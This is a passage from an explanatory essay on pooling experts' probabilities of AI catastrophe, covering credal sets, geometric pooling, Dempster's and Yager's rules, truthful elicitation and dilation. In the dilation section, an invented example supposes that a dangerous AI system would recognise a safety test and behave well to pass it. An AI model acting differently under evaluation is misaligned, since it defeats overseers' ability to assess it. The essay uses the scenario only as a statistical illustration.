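For the ten experts with ε = 0.1, this is 15.5% of the loss from a catastrophe, and nearly two thirds of it comes from ε rather than the experts' estimates. If losses have no upper limit, as some people think is true of human extinction, the worst case is infinite for any ε above zero. Chen and colleagues avoid this by learning from data a bounded region that holds most of the probability, allowing contamination only inside it, and limiting the rest with a separate assumption. This is sensible for house prices, but for AI risk the outcome people care about is probably in the part covered by the assumption.

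### Shrinking the hull

If the contamination q must lie within the experts' range, the same formula shrinks the convex hull towards its centre. If c is the centre, w is the weight on the experts' range, and a and b are the lower and upper probabilities, the interval runs from (1 − w)c + wa to (1 − w)c + wb.

With a weight of 0.25 and the mean as centre, the shrunken interval for the original panel is 4.6% to 9.6%. With the expert at 99%, it is 11.0% to 35.7%. The second interval is much narrower than 0.1% to 99%, but it doesn't overlap the first. One expert has moved every probability in the set, because the outlier affects both the centre and the range.

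The choice of centre can make this worse. *Attitude toward imprecise information* (Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues, 2008) derives a rule of this form from axioms about how people choose. Its centre is the set's Steiner point, a kind of geometric average of a shape, which for a single yes-or-no event is the midpoint of the interval. The midpoint depends only on the lowest and highest estimates, so the newcomer moves it from about 10% to about 50%, and the shrunken interval becomes 37.2% to 61.9%. An earlier model (Gajdos, 2004) takes the centre, or "anchor", as given in advance, which would let organisers use the mean or the median instead.

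The weight also has a different meaning from ε in a contamination class. For Gajdos and colleagues, it measures how much the decision maker dislikes imprecision. A weight of 0 gives ordinary expected utility, and a weight of 1 means planning for the worst member of the whole set. This is a matter of taste, so two ministries could properly use different weights for the same panel when making decisions. But a report of what experts think shouldn't depend on how cautious its reader is.

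### Geometric pooling

Marchetti and Antonucci work with credal networks, which are diagrams of connected variables that have sets of probabilities. They offer the geometric pool as a compromise between two methods. One is the hull, which a single source can stretch almost to 0–100%. The other treats every source as independent evidence, which can push the result beyond every source's probability. They also extend the pool to sources that give sets of probabilities. The earlier example of the dry day is an exception to their claim that a geometric pool always lies within the hull.

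The geometric pool of the ten experts is 2.8%, and adding the one at 99% raises it to 5.7%. If that expert instead says 99.9999%, the pool rises to 12.4%, although the mean is almost the same for either answer. The pool averages the logarithms of the experts' odds, which have no upper or lower limit, so one expert can move it as far as they like by giving a sufficiently extreme answer. An extreme sceptic can also lower the pool much more than the mean. One answer of exactly zero makes the pool zero, unless another expert says 100%.

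| Method | Ten experts | Eleventh says 99% | Eleventh says 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.1–20% | 0.1–99% | 0.0001–20% |
| Lowest and highest answers dropped | 0.5–15% | 0.5–20% | 0.1–15% |
| Contamination around the mean, ε = 0.1 | 5.5–15.5% | 13.1–23.1% | 5.0–15.0% |
| Contamination around the median, ε = 0.1 | 3.6–13.6% | 4.5–14.5% | 2.7–12.7% |
| Hull shrunk towards the mean, weight 0.25 | 4.6–9.6% | 11.0–35.7% | 4.2–9.2% |
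| Geometric pool | 2.8% | 5.7% | 1.1% |

Trimming and the median, the methods based on rank, are the least affected by one extreme expert because they ignore how far away an outlier is. This is an advantage only if that distance carries no information.

### When the outlier may be right

The expert at 99% might be a crank, or might have seen something that the others haven't. Dropping the answer amounts to being certain that it is worthless. Someone who gave this expert a 5% chance of being right, and otherwise trusted the mean of the other ten, would have a credence of 10.8% rather than 6.2%. For a risk this large, that is a big difference to settle with a rule that drops extreme answers.

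Recent work on robust aggregation mostly doesn't address this problem. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) reviews research on producing a single forecast with guaranteed limits on its error, not a set. *Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts* (Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2026) weights conflicting experts by their credibility on each kind of question, which improved accuracy when the experts were language models answering multiple-choice questions with known answers. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) builds its credal sets based on how well candidate models fit past data. A panel could similarly remove experts whose predictions failed, but only if those experts had made checkable predictions.

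Before choosing a formula, organisers can ask the expert to confirm the number and explain it. This would catch typing errors and misread questions, and it might discourage some exaggeration. If the expert has a good reason, the others can hear it and revise their own estimates. But if she insists on 99% for a bad reason, the upper bound of the hull stays at 99%.

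## How can experts who report ranges or degrees of ignorance be combined?

Every expert so far has given a single probability. An expert on AI may find that artificial and prefer to answer "between 1% and 5%", or to admit that she mostly doesn't know. If her range means that she rules out every probability outside it and favours none inside it, she is reporting a credal set of her own. (A 90% confidence interval is different, because it leaves a 10% chance that the right answer lies outside.)

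### Union, intersection or average

Suppose one expert reports 1–5% and another reports 3–20%. A panel's organisers could take the convex hull of the union, which keeps every probability that either expert allows and fills any gap between their ranges. They could take the intersection, which keeps only the probabilities that both allow. Or they could average the lower ends and the upper ends separately.

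| Method | Experts at 1–5% and 3–20% | With a third expert at 30–50% |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull of the union | 1–20% | 1–50% |
| Intersection | 3–5% | Empty |
| Averaged endpoints | 2–12.5% | 11.3–25% |

Troffaes (2006), in *Generalising the conjunction rule for aggregating conflicting expert opinions*, explains the hull and the intersection in terms of trust. Like the no-regrets condition, this explanation uses Walley's reading of the ends of a range as a buying price and a selling price. For a $100 ticket on catastrophe, these are $1 and $5 for the first expert and $3 and $20 for the second. Troffaes defines trusting someone as being willing to make every trade that they would make. A modeller who trusts both experts must be willing to buy at $3 and sell at $5, which gives the intersection. With the hull, both experts trust the modeller, who buys only at $1 and sells only at $20, trades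 that both experts would also make.

If the modeller also trusts the expert who reports 30–50%, she has to buy tickets at $30 and sell them at $5, so she loses $25 on each pair. She then knows she can't trust everyone on the panel, but she doesn't know whom to drop.

One fix is to use the intersection when there is one and the hull when there isn't, but Troffaes points out that this rule is unstable. If the second expert's range were 5–20%, the intersection would be exactly 5%. If she raised her lower end to 5.1%, there would be no intersection, and the panel's answer would jump from a single number to 1–20%.

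Stewart and Ojea Quintana extend their method to imprecise experts by taking the hull of the union, and they reject the intersection as a form of consensus. They argue that when experts contradict each other, the group can't rule anything out, and that the hull represents this as complete uncertainty. This claim is too strong, because the three experts above contradict each other but all rule out 60%, and their hull excludes it too.

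Averaging the endpoints always gives an answer, but Nau, in *The aggregation of imprecise probabilities*, found the theoretical rationale for it unclear. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, have since supplied one. They assume that the experts and the decision maker share the same values and judge every option by its worst expected value. They then prove that a Pareto condition, which makes the decision maker respect certain agreements among the experts, holds exactly when her set consists of all the averages

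w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₂,

where p₁ comes from the first expert's range, p₂ comes from the second's, and w comes from some set of acceptable weights. If the only acceptable weight is one half, the result is 2–12.5%, the same as averaging the endpoints. If every weight is acceptable, the result is the hull. Weights between 40% and 60% give 1.8–14%. The condition does not say which weights to accept, so someone still has to choose.

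Averaging endpoints also obscures disagreement. The width of the averaged range is the average of the experts' widths, however far apart their ranges are. If the sceptic gave a single probability of 0.12% and the concerned expert gave 20%, the average would be 10.06%, with no imprecision. With three experts, the averaged range of 11.3–25% contains no probability that the lowest or the highest expert accepts. Some evidence suggests that averaging works in practice. The notes *aggregating expert intervals* (2016) credit Lyon, Wintle and Burgman with finding in 2015 that a simple clipped average performed well, though success on questions with known answers may not carry over to AI catastrophe.

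### Adding confidence to a range

Several proposals require more information than the two ends of each expert's range. In 1998 Serafín Moral and José del Sagrado suggested widening an unreliable expert's range before combining it with the others. Enough widening makes contradictory ranges overlap, but the result then depends heavily on how much the organisers choose to widen them. Troffaes instead asks the modeller how far she trusts each expert, then uses linear programming to derive weights for the groups of experts whose ranges are compatible.

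Nau asks the experts themselves how confident they are in each bound. Each expert has a limited sum to bet with and states what fraction of it she would risk at each price. She might risk all of it at bounds of 1% and 20%, but only half at bounds of 3% and 10%. Nau then imagines an opponent who can bet against the whole panel. For each probability the opponent might hold, Nau calculates the share of the panel's money the opponent would expect to win and subtracts it from one. The resulting curve equals one wherever the opponent would decline every bet. The panel's curve is the average of the experts' individual curves, weighted by the sums they bring.

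If the experts at 1–5% and 3–20% would risk everything at their stated bounds, their combined curve equals 1 between 3% and 5%, the intersection of their ranges. Outside the intersection it falls, but not straight to zero. Adding the expert at 30–50%, with the same sum to bet, lowers the curve's maximum to about 0.87, so an opponent could guarantee winning 13% of the panel's money by betting against all three. That 13% is a useful measure of how badly the experts contradict each other, but the location of the maximum is less useful because it is at 30%, which two of the three experts rule out.

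According to the abstract of *The aggregation of imprecise probabilities*, this method suits a small group of experts and a few discrete, ambiguous events, which describes a panel on AI risk fairly well. Nau's alternative is to let the experts bet with each other and infer the group's opinion from the market prices. This suits AI risk badly because a price reflects a person's probability multiplied by how much she would value money if the event happened, and money would be worth little after an existential catastrophe. Bets on a catastrophe would therefore have low prices even if all the traders thought one was likely.

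*Confidence, consensus and aggregation* (Hill, 2023) also builds on confidence in beliefs. Its approach includes the linear pool as a special case but allows for experts who know more about some questions than others. A specialist in cyberattacks could therefore count for more on cyberattacks than on biological weapons, whereas an ordinary linear pool gives her the same weight on both.

### Separating ignorance from evidence

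A range can also be written as two lower bounds, one on the probability of a claim and one on the probability of its negation (Ivanovska and Slavkovik, 2019, *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments*). An expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1–5% gives at least 1% to catastrophe and at least 95% to no catastrophe. An expert who abstains gives at least 0% to each, which commits her to nothing.

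The first expert's two bounds add up to 96%, leaving 4% unassigned. A belief function treats this remainder as ignorance. Glenn Shafer developed the theory of belief functions in a 1976 book, extending work by the statistician Arthur Dempster. Lohn applies it to AI risk by splitting an expert's answer into three parts that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Belief in catastrophe is C, the strength of the evidence for it. Plausibility is C + I, or one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

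Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, so the triplet for rolling a star is (1/6, 2/6, 3/6). Belief in a star is about 17%, because you know one of the six sides has a star. Plausibility is about 67%, because the three unseen sides might all have stars too.

For a single expert on a yes-or-no question, this is another way to write a range. The expert at 1–5% has the triplet (0.01, 0.95, 0.04). But the rules for combining belief functions don't treat the numbers as ranges, and Lohn warns that after combining conflicting experts, Belief and Plausibility may no longer be bounds on a probability.

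When an expert gives a single probability of catastrophe, the organisers have to decide how to divide the rest between no catastrophe and ignorance. If she says 20%, she may mean that she is 80% certain there will be no catastrophe, which gives (0.2, 0.8, 0), or that she has some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, which gives (0.2, 0, 0.8). An analyst who considers her only 30% reliable could multiply the first two entries of (0.2, 0.8, 0) by 0.3 and assign the rest to ignorance, giving (0.06, 0.24, 0.7).

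### Dempster's rule and Yager's rule

Lohn's main example has one expert at 15% and another at 20%, neither with any ignorance. Both rules start by multiplying the experts' numbers.

| | Second expert: catastrophe, 20% | Second expert: none, 80% |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: catastrophe, 15% | 3%, agreement on catastrophe | 12%, conflict |
| First expert: none, 85% | 17%, conflict | 68%, agreement on none |

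The conflict adds up to 29%. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the other 71% to add up to 100%, so Belief in catastrophe is 3%/71%, or 4.2%. Plausibility is the same, because no ignorance remains. Yager's rule instead moves the conflict into ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 3% + 29% = 32%.

It seems odd that experts at 15% and 20% should jointly support 4.2%. The explanation is that Dempster's rule counts each opinion as separate evidence and measures it from a starting point of 50%. Compared with 50%, both experts have found evidence against catastrophe, and two independent pieces of evidence against it are stronger than one. In odds, the calculation is

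(15/85) × (20/80) ≈ 0.044,

which is a probability of 4.2%. Without ignorance, in other words, Dempster's rule is the multiplicative pool with a neutral calibrating function.

A different starting point can reverse the result. If both experts had started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, then 15% and 20% would each reflect evidence for catastrophe. Multiplying the experts' odds counts the starting odds twice, so we divide the product by 1/9 to count them only once. The combined odds are then about 0.40, which is a probability of 28%. Few people would call 50% a neutral starting point for an existential catastrophe by 2100, so the choice of starting point matters a lot.

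Yager's rule has a different problem. It counts some of the experts' uncertainty about the outcome as conflict between them, even when they agree. Two experts who both say 20%, with no ignorance, have a conflict of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, which is more than the 29% for the experts at 15% and 20%. The rule gives the two who agree a combined Belief of 4% and a Plausibility of 36%.

In the running example, if the experts report no ignorance, Dempster's rule gives 0.03%, while Yager's gives a Belief of 0.02% and a Plausibility of 20.1%. The Plausibility is almost the same as the hull's upper bound, but the Belief is only a fifth of the sceptic's estimate. Dempster's rule also gives a low result when the experts report ranges. It combines 1–5% and 3–20% into about 0.3–1.0%, although their intersection is 3–5%.

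### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, gave the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. In *Zadeh Example*, one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. A second doctor gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, and the product of their probabilities for it is 0.01%. Dempster's rule discards the other 99.99% as conflict and rescales the 0.01% to certainty, so the combined diagnosis is a tumour, even though both doctors considered it very unlikely.

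The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose one expert gives 99% to no catastrophe and 1% to a lesser catastrophe, and another gives 99% to extinction and 1% to a lesser catastrophe. Their combined opinion is that a lesser catastrophe is certain.

Defenders of the rule reply that the example is badly modelled. *Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example* traces this reply to a 2005 paper by Rolf Haenni. Each doctor has given the other's diagnosis a probability of exactly zero, so if both are completely reliable, a tumour is the only diagnosis left. But nobody would believe that two doctors who disagree so sharply are both completely reliable. If an analyst treats each as only 90% reliable and assigns the other 10% to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a sensible answer: about 47% each to meningitis and concussion, 1% to a tumour, and 5% to ignorance.

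*Zadeh Example* instead rebuilds the problem as a small network and gets the same result as the disjunctive rule, which assumes only that at least one doctor is right. Both give 98% to "meningitis or concussion" without favoring either diagnosis. Another version of Dempster's rule skips the rescaling, so the 99.99% conflict stays visible as a warning. *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination* (Pichon and Denœux, 2010) offers a justification for that version, based on the principle of committing to no more than the evidence requires.

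These replies defend the rule by changing its inputs. That is fair when the analyst knows how reliable the experts are. But no expert on AI risk has a track record that would show whether they are 90% or 30% reliable. Lohn accepts that the variety of rules and their sometimes strange results are "an important shortcoming", and cites Zadeh's *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986) on the paradoxes.

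### Shared or independent evidence

Lohn recommends Dempster's or Yager's rule for experts who contribute independent evidence, and the geometric pool (which he calls logarithmic pooling) for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. For triplets, the geometric pool takes the geometric mean of the experts' values for each of C, N and I, then rescales the three means. The table gives Belief and Plausibility for the experts at 15% and 20% under each treatment of the remainder.

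| What the analyst assumes | Dempster | Yager | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | 4.2% | 3–32% | 17.4% |
| The rest is ignorance | 32–100% | 32–100% | 17.4–100% |
| No ignorance, but experts only 30% reliable | 7.8–58% | 7.6–59% | 5.2–75% |

The assumption about the remainder affects the result at least as much as the choice of combination rule does. Under Dempster's rule, changing that assumption raises Belief in catastrophe from 4.2% to 32%, even though both experts' numbers stay the same.

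It is hard to defend treating AI experts as independent, because most of them read the same papers and argue with each other. If ten such experts each gave a probability of 20% and reported no ignorance, Dempster's rule would multiply odds of 1 to 4 ten times and give a probability of about one in a million. The geometric pool would stay at 20%, which is far more reasonable if all ten relied on the same reports. Dempster's rule is better suited to evidence from separate sources, such as a laboratory test of one AI system and a study of how governments responded to past accidents, provided neither relies on the other and the starting point is right.

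The geometric pool of triplets has a flaw much like the one Zadeh found in Dempster's rule. Suppose one expert reports (0.15, 0, 0.85) and the other (0.2, 0.8, 0). The pooled N is zero because the first expert has no evidence against catastrophe, and the pooled I is zero because the second has no ignorance. Only C is left, so rescaling raises it to 100%, even though the experts' certainty of catastrophe was only 15% and 20%. Dempster's rule gives a more sensible 23% here. An organiser who pools triplets geometrically therefore has to make sure that nobody enters a zero.

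### The order of combining experts

Lohn says that the geometric pool suits shared evidence partly because it is externally Bayesian. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if pooling the experts' probabilities and then updating on evidence gives the same result as updating first and then pooling. Lohn instead describes it as meaning that the order of combining experts doesn't matter, which is a different property, and a rule can have either one without the other.

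Lohn's test compares two ways of combining three experts. The first combines A and B, then combines the result with C. The second combines A with C and B with C, then combines those two results. Lohn says that averaging gives different answers, but averaging with equal weights at each step gives the same answer. If A says 15%, B says 20% and C says 50%, both methods give 33.75%, because C gets half of the weight and A and B get a quarter each.

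Order also matters for both kinds of average, because whoever joins last gets half of the weight. If A and the third expert are combined first and B joins last, arithmetic averaging gives 26.25% instead of 33.75%, and geometric pooling gives 24.5% instead of 31.4%. Pooling all three at once, with fixed weights, removes the dependence on order.

De Cooman and Troffaes, in *Coherent lower previsions in systems modelling*, argue that the result shouldn't depend on the order in which experts are combined, since nothing about the experts makes one order right. Dempster's rule meets this requirement, but Yager's doesn't if one adds experts one at a time. If the same three experts report no ignorance, Yager's rule gives a Belief in catastrophe of 16% when the expert at 50% comes last and 11.5% when the expert at 20% does.

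### Turning a triplet back into a probability

Lohn calculates a probability from a triplet as C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance. This amounts to assuming that the missing evidence would divide between catastrophe and no catastrophe in the same proportion as the known evidence. For the die, it means assuming that a third of the unseen sides have stars. Another method splits the ignorance equally, so the probability is C + I/2.

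| Triplet | C/(C + N) | Ignorance split equally |
|---|---|---|
| Die with three unseen sides: (1/6, 2/6, 3/6) | 33% | 42% |
| Very little evidence: (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) | 25% | 50% |
| Lohn's hypothetical sceptics: (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) | 0.1% | 25% |
| Lohn's hypothetical concerned group: (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998) | 25% | 50% |

The choice hardly matters when an expert has little ignorance, but it determines the result when an expert has a lot. In the second row, the known evidence covers only 0.4% of the question, so dividing the other 99.6% in the same proportion relies heavily on very little evidence. Lohn says in a footnote that ignorance acts like a starting probability of one half, but someone who started at 50% and had seen almost no evidence would presumably still be close to 50%.

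Lohn uses the last two rows to show one of his main points, that sceptics and concerned experts could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, although their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. If the ignorance is split equally, their probabilities differ only by a factor of two. The same Belief can still go with different probabilities, but most of the 250-fold gap comes from the formula.

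Splitting ignorance equally is not clearly better. If the question distinguished extinction, a lesser catastrophe and neither, an equal split would give catastrophe two thirds of the ignorance instead of half. Distrusting an expert can also raise the probability attributed to her. If she says 20% with no ignorance and the analyst considers her 30% reliable, an equal split would count her as saying 41%. Under C/(C + N) she would still count as saying 20%, as if the analyst trusted her completely. The triplet gives no reason to prefer either method's result, since (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) is consistent with any probability from 0.1% to 99.7%.

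### Getting experts to report honest ranges

All of these methods depend on experts reporting their ranges truthfully, which is harder to reward than honest reporting of a single probability. The quadratic scoring rule rewards honesty from someone with a single probability, but an expert whose range is 5–20% has no single expected penalty for any answer. The best report is 5% if the probability is 5% and 20% if it is 20%, and she has no basis for choosing between them. Several impossibility theorems published since 2012 show that fixed scoring rules cannot strictly reward honest imprecise forecasts.

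Singh, Chau and Muandet recover these negative results in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* and then find a way around them. If the decision maker tells the expert how she will use the range, for instance by averaging over it or by planning for the worst case, the expert can judge possible reports in the same way. But an expert who knows exactly which method will be used may be able to manipulate the result, so the decision maker reveals only the probability of using each method and then picks one at random.

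A simplified case shows why the randomness helps. If a ministry will score only the upper end of each range, an expert has a reason to report her upper end honestly but no reason to take care over the lower one. If the ministry instead tosses a coin to decide which end to score, and she judges each end by the corresponding end of her own opinion, her best report is her actual range, 5–20%.

This improves on the earlier theorems, but it requires the expert to resolve her uncertainty in the same way as the decision maker. It also cannot show whether she accepts compromises between the probabilities in her set, because two sets with the same convex hull produce the same range of expected scores. Like other scoring rules, it is little help for forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100, though a panel could use it for forecasts about AI over the next year or two.

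An expert can provide a triplet by answering only two questions, one about how certain she is that the event will happen and one about how certain she is that it won't. Lohn acknowledges that the answers may be no more accurate than probabilities. Forecasters have had much more practice with probabilities, though it may be easier to judge an expert's reliability than the truth of her claims. Bets can also be used to elicit ranges, but Nau points out that bettors have to consider what their opponents know. An expert who fears that the other side is better informed will buy only at a lower price and sell only at a higher one, so her betting range will be wider than her actual uncertainty.

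## What happens to the set when new evidence arrives?

A credal set represents opinion at one date. When the experts learn something, the usual rule is conditioning, which updates every member of the set by Bayes' rule and keeps them all. If P is the set and E is the evidence, the new probabilities of an event X are

{p(X given E) : p is in P and p(E) > 0}.

The last clause is needed because Bayes' rule divides by p(E), which cannot be zero. Conditioning drops only the members that gave the evidence zero probability. An expert who thought the evidence a thousand times less likely than her colleagues did stays in the set and counts as much as before. Including compromises between members doesn't change the bounds, because the convex hull is externally Bayesian.

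Suppose the sceptic at 0.12% and the concerned expert at 20% see several independent pieces of evidence and agree about what each one means. The table shows the interval between their probabilities if every piece is four times as likely when catastrophe is coming, and if every piece is four times as likely when it isn't.

| Pieces of evidence | All alarming | Width in percentage points | All reassuring |
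|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12–20% | 19.9 | 0.12–20% |
| 1 | 0.48–50% | 49.5 | 0.03–5.9% |
| 3 | 7.1–94.1% | 87.0 | 0.002–0.4% |
| 5 | 55.2–99.6% | 44.4 | 0.0001–0.02% |
| 7 | 95.2–99.98% | 4.8 | 0.00001–0.002% |

Reassuring evidence narrows the interval immediately, but as alarming evidence accumulates, the interval widens a great deal before it narrows. Each piece of evidence multiplies both experts' odds by the same factor, so the concerned expert's odds stay 208 times the sceptic's. Their probabilities end up close in percentage points only because both approach 0% or 100%.

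### When opinions converge

When critics object that Bayesians' starting probabilities, or priors, are subjective, Bayesians often reply that evidence eventually makes them irrelevant. As Stewart and Nielsen put it in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, priors "wash out" in the limit. Leonard Savage proved a result of this kind in 1954, and David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved another in 1962. Stewart and Ojea Quintana give the conditions as enough evidence and agreement about which events have probability zero.

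The first condition matters because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. Some superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave extinction from AI a probability of exactly zero. If a panel includes one of them, the lower probability of extinction stays at zero until the panel observes something this forecaster had thought impossible.

The second condition is harder to meet. Two people who disagree about a coin's bias can toss it a thousand times, but whether a catastrophe happens by 2100 is settled only once. Years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence. If both experts spread their risk evenly over 75 years, then after 25 years without a catastrophe the concerned expert's probability for the remaining 50 is 14.3%, and the sceptic's is 0.08%. Other evidence is indirect, and even one of the best near-term questions from the adversarial collaboration would have closed little of the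 gap between its groups. Stewart and Ojea Quintana also repeat Keynes's point that there are reasons not to care much about the long run, which seems right for a question with a deadline.

### How a test can destroy agreement

The calculations so far assumed that the experts read the evidence in the same way. Suppose instead that two experts both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% but disagree about a safety test on a new AI system. The suspicious expert thinks that a system capable of causing a catastrophe would recognise the test and behave well, whereas a harmless one would usually blunder. She gives a pass a probability of 0.8 if catastrophe is coming and 0.2 if it isn't. The trusting expert takes the test at face value and reverses the two figures. (Both experts are invented.)

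If the system passes, the suspicious expert's probability of catastrophe becomes

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08/0.26 ≈ 30.8%,

and the trusting expert's becomes

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.02/0.74 ≈ 2.7%.

If it fails, they swap.

| | Before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious expert | 10% | 30.8% | 2.7% |
| Trusting expert | 10% | 2.7% | 30.8% |
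| Credal set | 10% | 2.7–30.8% | 2.7–30.8% |
| Equal average, then update | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Update, then equal average | 10% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The panel goes from complete agreement on 10% to an interval of 2.7–30.8%, whatever the test result. This looks odd, but so do the results of averaging. Averaging before the test leaves the group at 10% either way, even though both experts think the test is relevant. Averaging afterwards gives 16.7% either way, so the group could predict before the test that its probability would rise by two thirds.

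The widening of an event's interval whichever way an observation turns out is called dilation. Levi and Seidenfeld reported an example to the statistician I. J. Good after he published a paper on the value of evidence in 1967, and Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study in 1993. An experiment dilates an event E if, for every possible result H,

lower P(E given H) < lower P(E) ≤ upper P(E) < upper P(E given H).

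Seidenfeld and Wasserman call this strict dilation and also study weaker versions, in which some of the bounds may stay where they were.

Their conditions for it depend on whether members of the set see E and H as connected. The measure that Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, use to restate them is

S = p(E and H) / (p(E) × p(H)).

S is 1 if E and H are independent under p, above 1 if H is evidence for E, and below 1 if H is evidence against E. For a pass, S is about 3.1 for the suspicious expert and 0.27 for the trusting one. If dilation occurs, any member that gives E its lowest probability after a result must have S below 1 for that result, and any member that gives E its highest must have S above 1. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Dilation is guaranteed if, for every result, some member at the lower bound before the experiment has S below 1 and some member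 at the upper bound before the experiment has S above 1.

Seidenfeld and Wasserman also proved that if a closed convex set dilates, then for each result some member treats the event and the result as independent. In the example, that member is the equal average. It gives a pass a 50% chance whether or not catastrophe is coming, so its probability of catastrophe stayed at 10%.

A panel is most exposed to dilation on questions where its experts seem to agree. If they start from the same probability, any disagreement about whether a given test result should raise or lower it is enough for dilation, which is much harder to produce when they start far apart. In the running example, the concerned expert's 20% can rise after a pass or after a fail, but not both. The upper bound could therefore rise in both cases only if one result lifted the sceptic from 0.12% to above 20%. That result would have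 to be more than 208 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

More tests of the same kind drive the two experts further apart. After three passes in a row, the suspicious expert is at 87.7% and the trusting expert at 0.2%. The convergence theorems don't apply, because each expert has given the other's reading of the test no chance of being right. Giving the other's reading a small chance helps little. Suppose each expert gives it 5%, and the system then passes 80% of a very long series of tests. The suspicious expert ends up at about 68% and the trusting expert at about 0.6%, and further testing won't change these figures. One would expect an 80% pass rate if catastrophe is coming and the suspicious reading is right, but also if it isn't coming and the trusting reading is right. To tell these cases apart, the experts would need test results from systems they already knew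 to be dangerous or safe. Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman found a related effect in *Divisive conditioning* (1997), where dilation persists as data accumulate in certain robust Bayesian models.

Seidenfeld and his co-authors have presented dilation as the opposite of convergence, but Stewart and Nielsen question the contrast. The convergence results concern the largest disagreement between two people over any event, while dilation concerns one event. In the example, the test result increases the experts' disagreement about catastrophe but reduces their largest disagreement. Before the test, they disagreed most about whether the system would either pass and be followed by catastrophe or fail and be followed by none. The suspicious expert gave that 80% and the trusting expert gave it 20%, a difference of 60 percentage points. After they see the result, they differ by at most about 28 points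 on any event.

### Paying to avoid free information

Good's 1967 paper showed that someone who has a single probability function and maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding. Ramsey and Savage had the same idea earlier. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with this result.

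Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, a ministry can buy complete protection for 15, and it judges each policy by its worst expected value under any member of the set. Before the safety test, both experts put the expected loss at 10, so the ministry doesn't buy protection. After either result, the worst expected loss is 30.8, so it does. If the ministry foresees this, it should be willing to pay up to 5 to have the test cancelled, because the test will replace an expected loss of 10 with a certain cost of 15.

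Either expert would welcome the test if the decision were hers alone. The suspicious expert would buy protection only after a pass, to which she gives a 26% chance. After a fail she would accept an expected loss of 2.7. Her expected cost with the test is

0.26 × 15 + 0.74 × 2.7 ≈ 5.9,

compared with 10 without it. The trusting expert would buy only after a fail, and his expected cost is also 5.9. Each thinks that the test is worth about 4 units, yet a ministry that takes both of them seriously would pay 5 to avoid it. This is an embarrassing result for anyone who advises ministries to use credal sets.

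One reply is that the problem lies in the decision rule. In *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, Pedersen and Wheeler use a $1 bet to show that the worst-case rule can require a person to refuse free information, whereas E-admissibility permits refusal but never requires it. Seidenfeld concluded that one should reject the worst-case rule and keep dilation. Even permitting refusal may seem too much. Pedersen and Wheeler mention a tie-break that they say removes this permission, which is to choose among the E-admissible options using the least informative probability. This works for their bet, where that probability is 50% before and after the experiment. It doesn't work for the ministry if "least informative" means closest to 50%, because the ministry would then use 30.8% after either result and still buy protection both times.

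Another reply, which James Joyce made in 2011, is that the test was never irrelevant. As Pedersen and Wheeler report his argument, one event can be uninformative about another because the two are independent or because they interact in a way that nobody knows. A person who can't say whether a pass makes catastrophe more or less likely has no justification for treating the two as independent. The two experts are in a similar position as a group. They agreed on 10% for catastrophe, but before the test their probabilities for "catastrophe and a pass" were 8% and 2%. They already disagreed, and asking them only about catastrophe would not have revealed it.

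Critics also object that if the panel knows it will have an interval of 2.7–30.8% tomorrow, it should have that interval today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the interval is the same after either result but the set is not. The suspicious expert holds 30.8% after a pass, and the trusting expert holds it after a fail. Each expert is also consistent, because her current 10% is the average of the probabilities she expects to have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. For the suspicious expert, that average is 0.26 × 30.8% + 0.74 × 2.7%.

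Pedersen and Wheeler accept that some dilation comes from bad modelling. They call it improper when the model omits a known relationship between the events, such as independence. They think proper dilation can be a useful warning that the events may interact in an unknown way. They also doubt that people should always accept free information. Good's proof relies on strong assumptions about a person's future preferences, beliefs and decisions, and they think there are reasonable exceptions even for people with precise probabilities.

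These replies explain the widening well but are less helpful to the ministry, which still has to choose a policy with less agreement than it had before. Organisers can at least find the problem early by asking experts how they would update after each possible result. A ministry that knew about the disagreement would be less likely to treat 10% as settled, though if it planned for the worst case, it would still have a reason to cancel the test.

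Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, consider two ways to avoid dilation: changing how people update, and restricting which credal sets are reasonable. Kyburg took the first approach, with a theory that always uses the most precise estimate available and so conflicts with Bayesian conditioning. Here it would presumably keep the panel at 10% after the test, even though neither expert believes that number any more. Restricting the sets would mean ruling out one expert's reading of the test before anyone had run it. Either approach might suit an individual forming her own opinion, but both are poor ways to report what a panel thinks.

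### Sets that never narrow

Someone who knows nothing about a question might want to use every probability from 0 to 1. The trouble is that no evidence would then narrow the interval. If x is a member's starting probability for a claim, a is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and b its probability if the claim is false, the updated probability is

ax / (ax + b(1 − x)).

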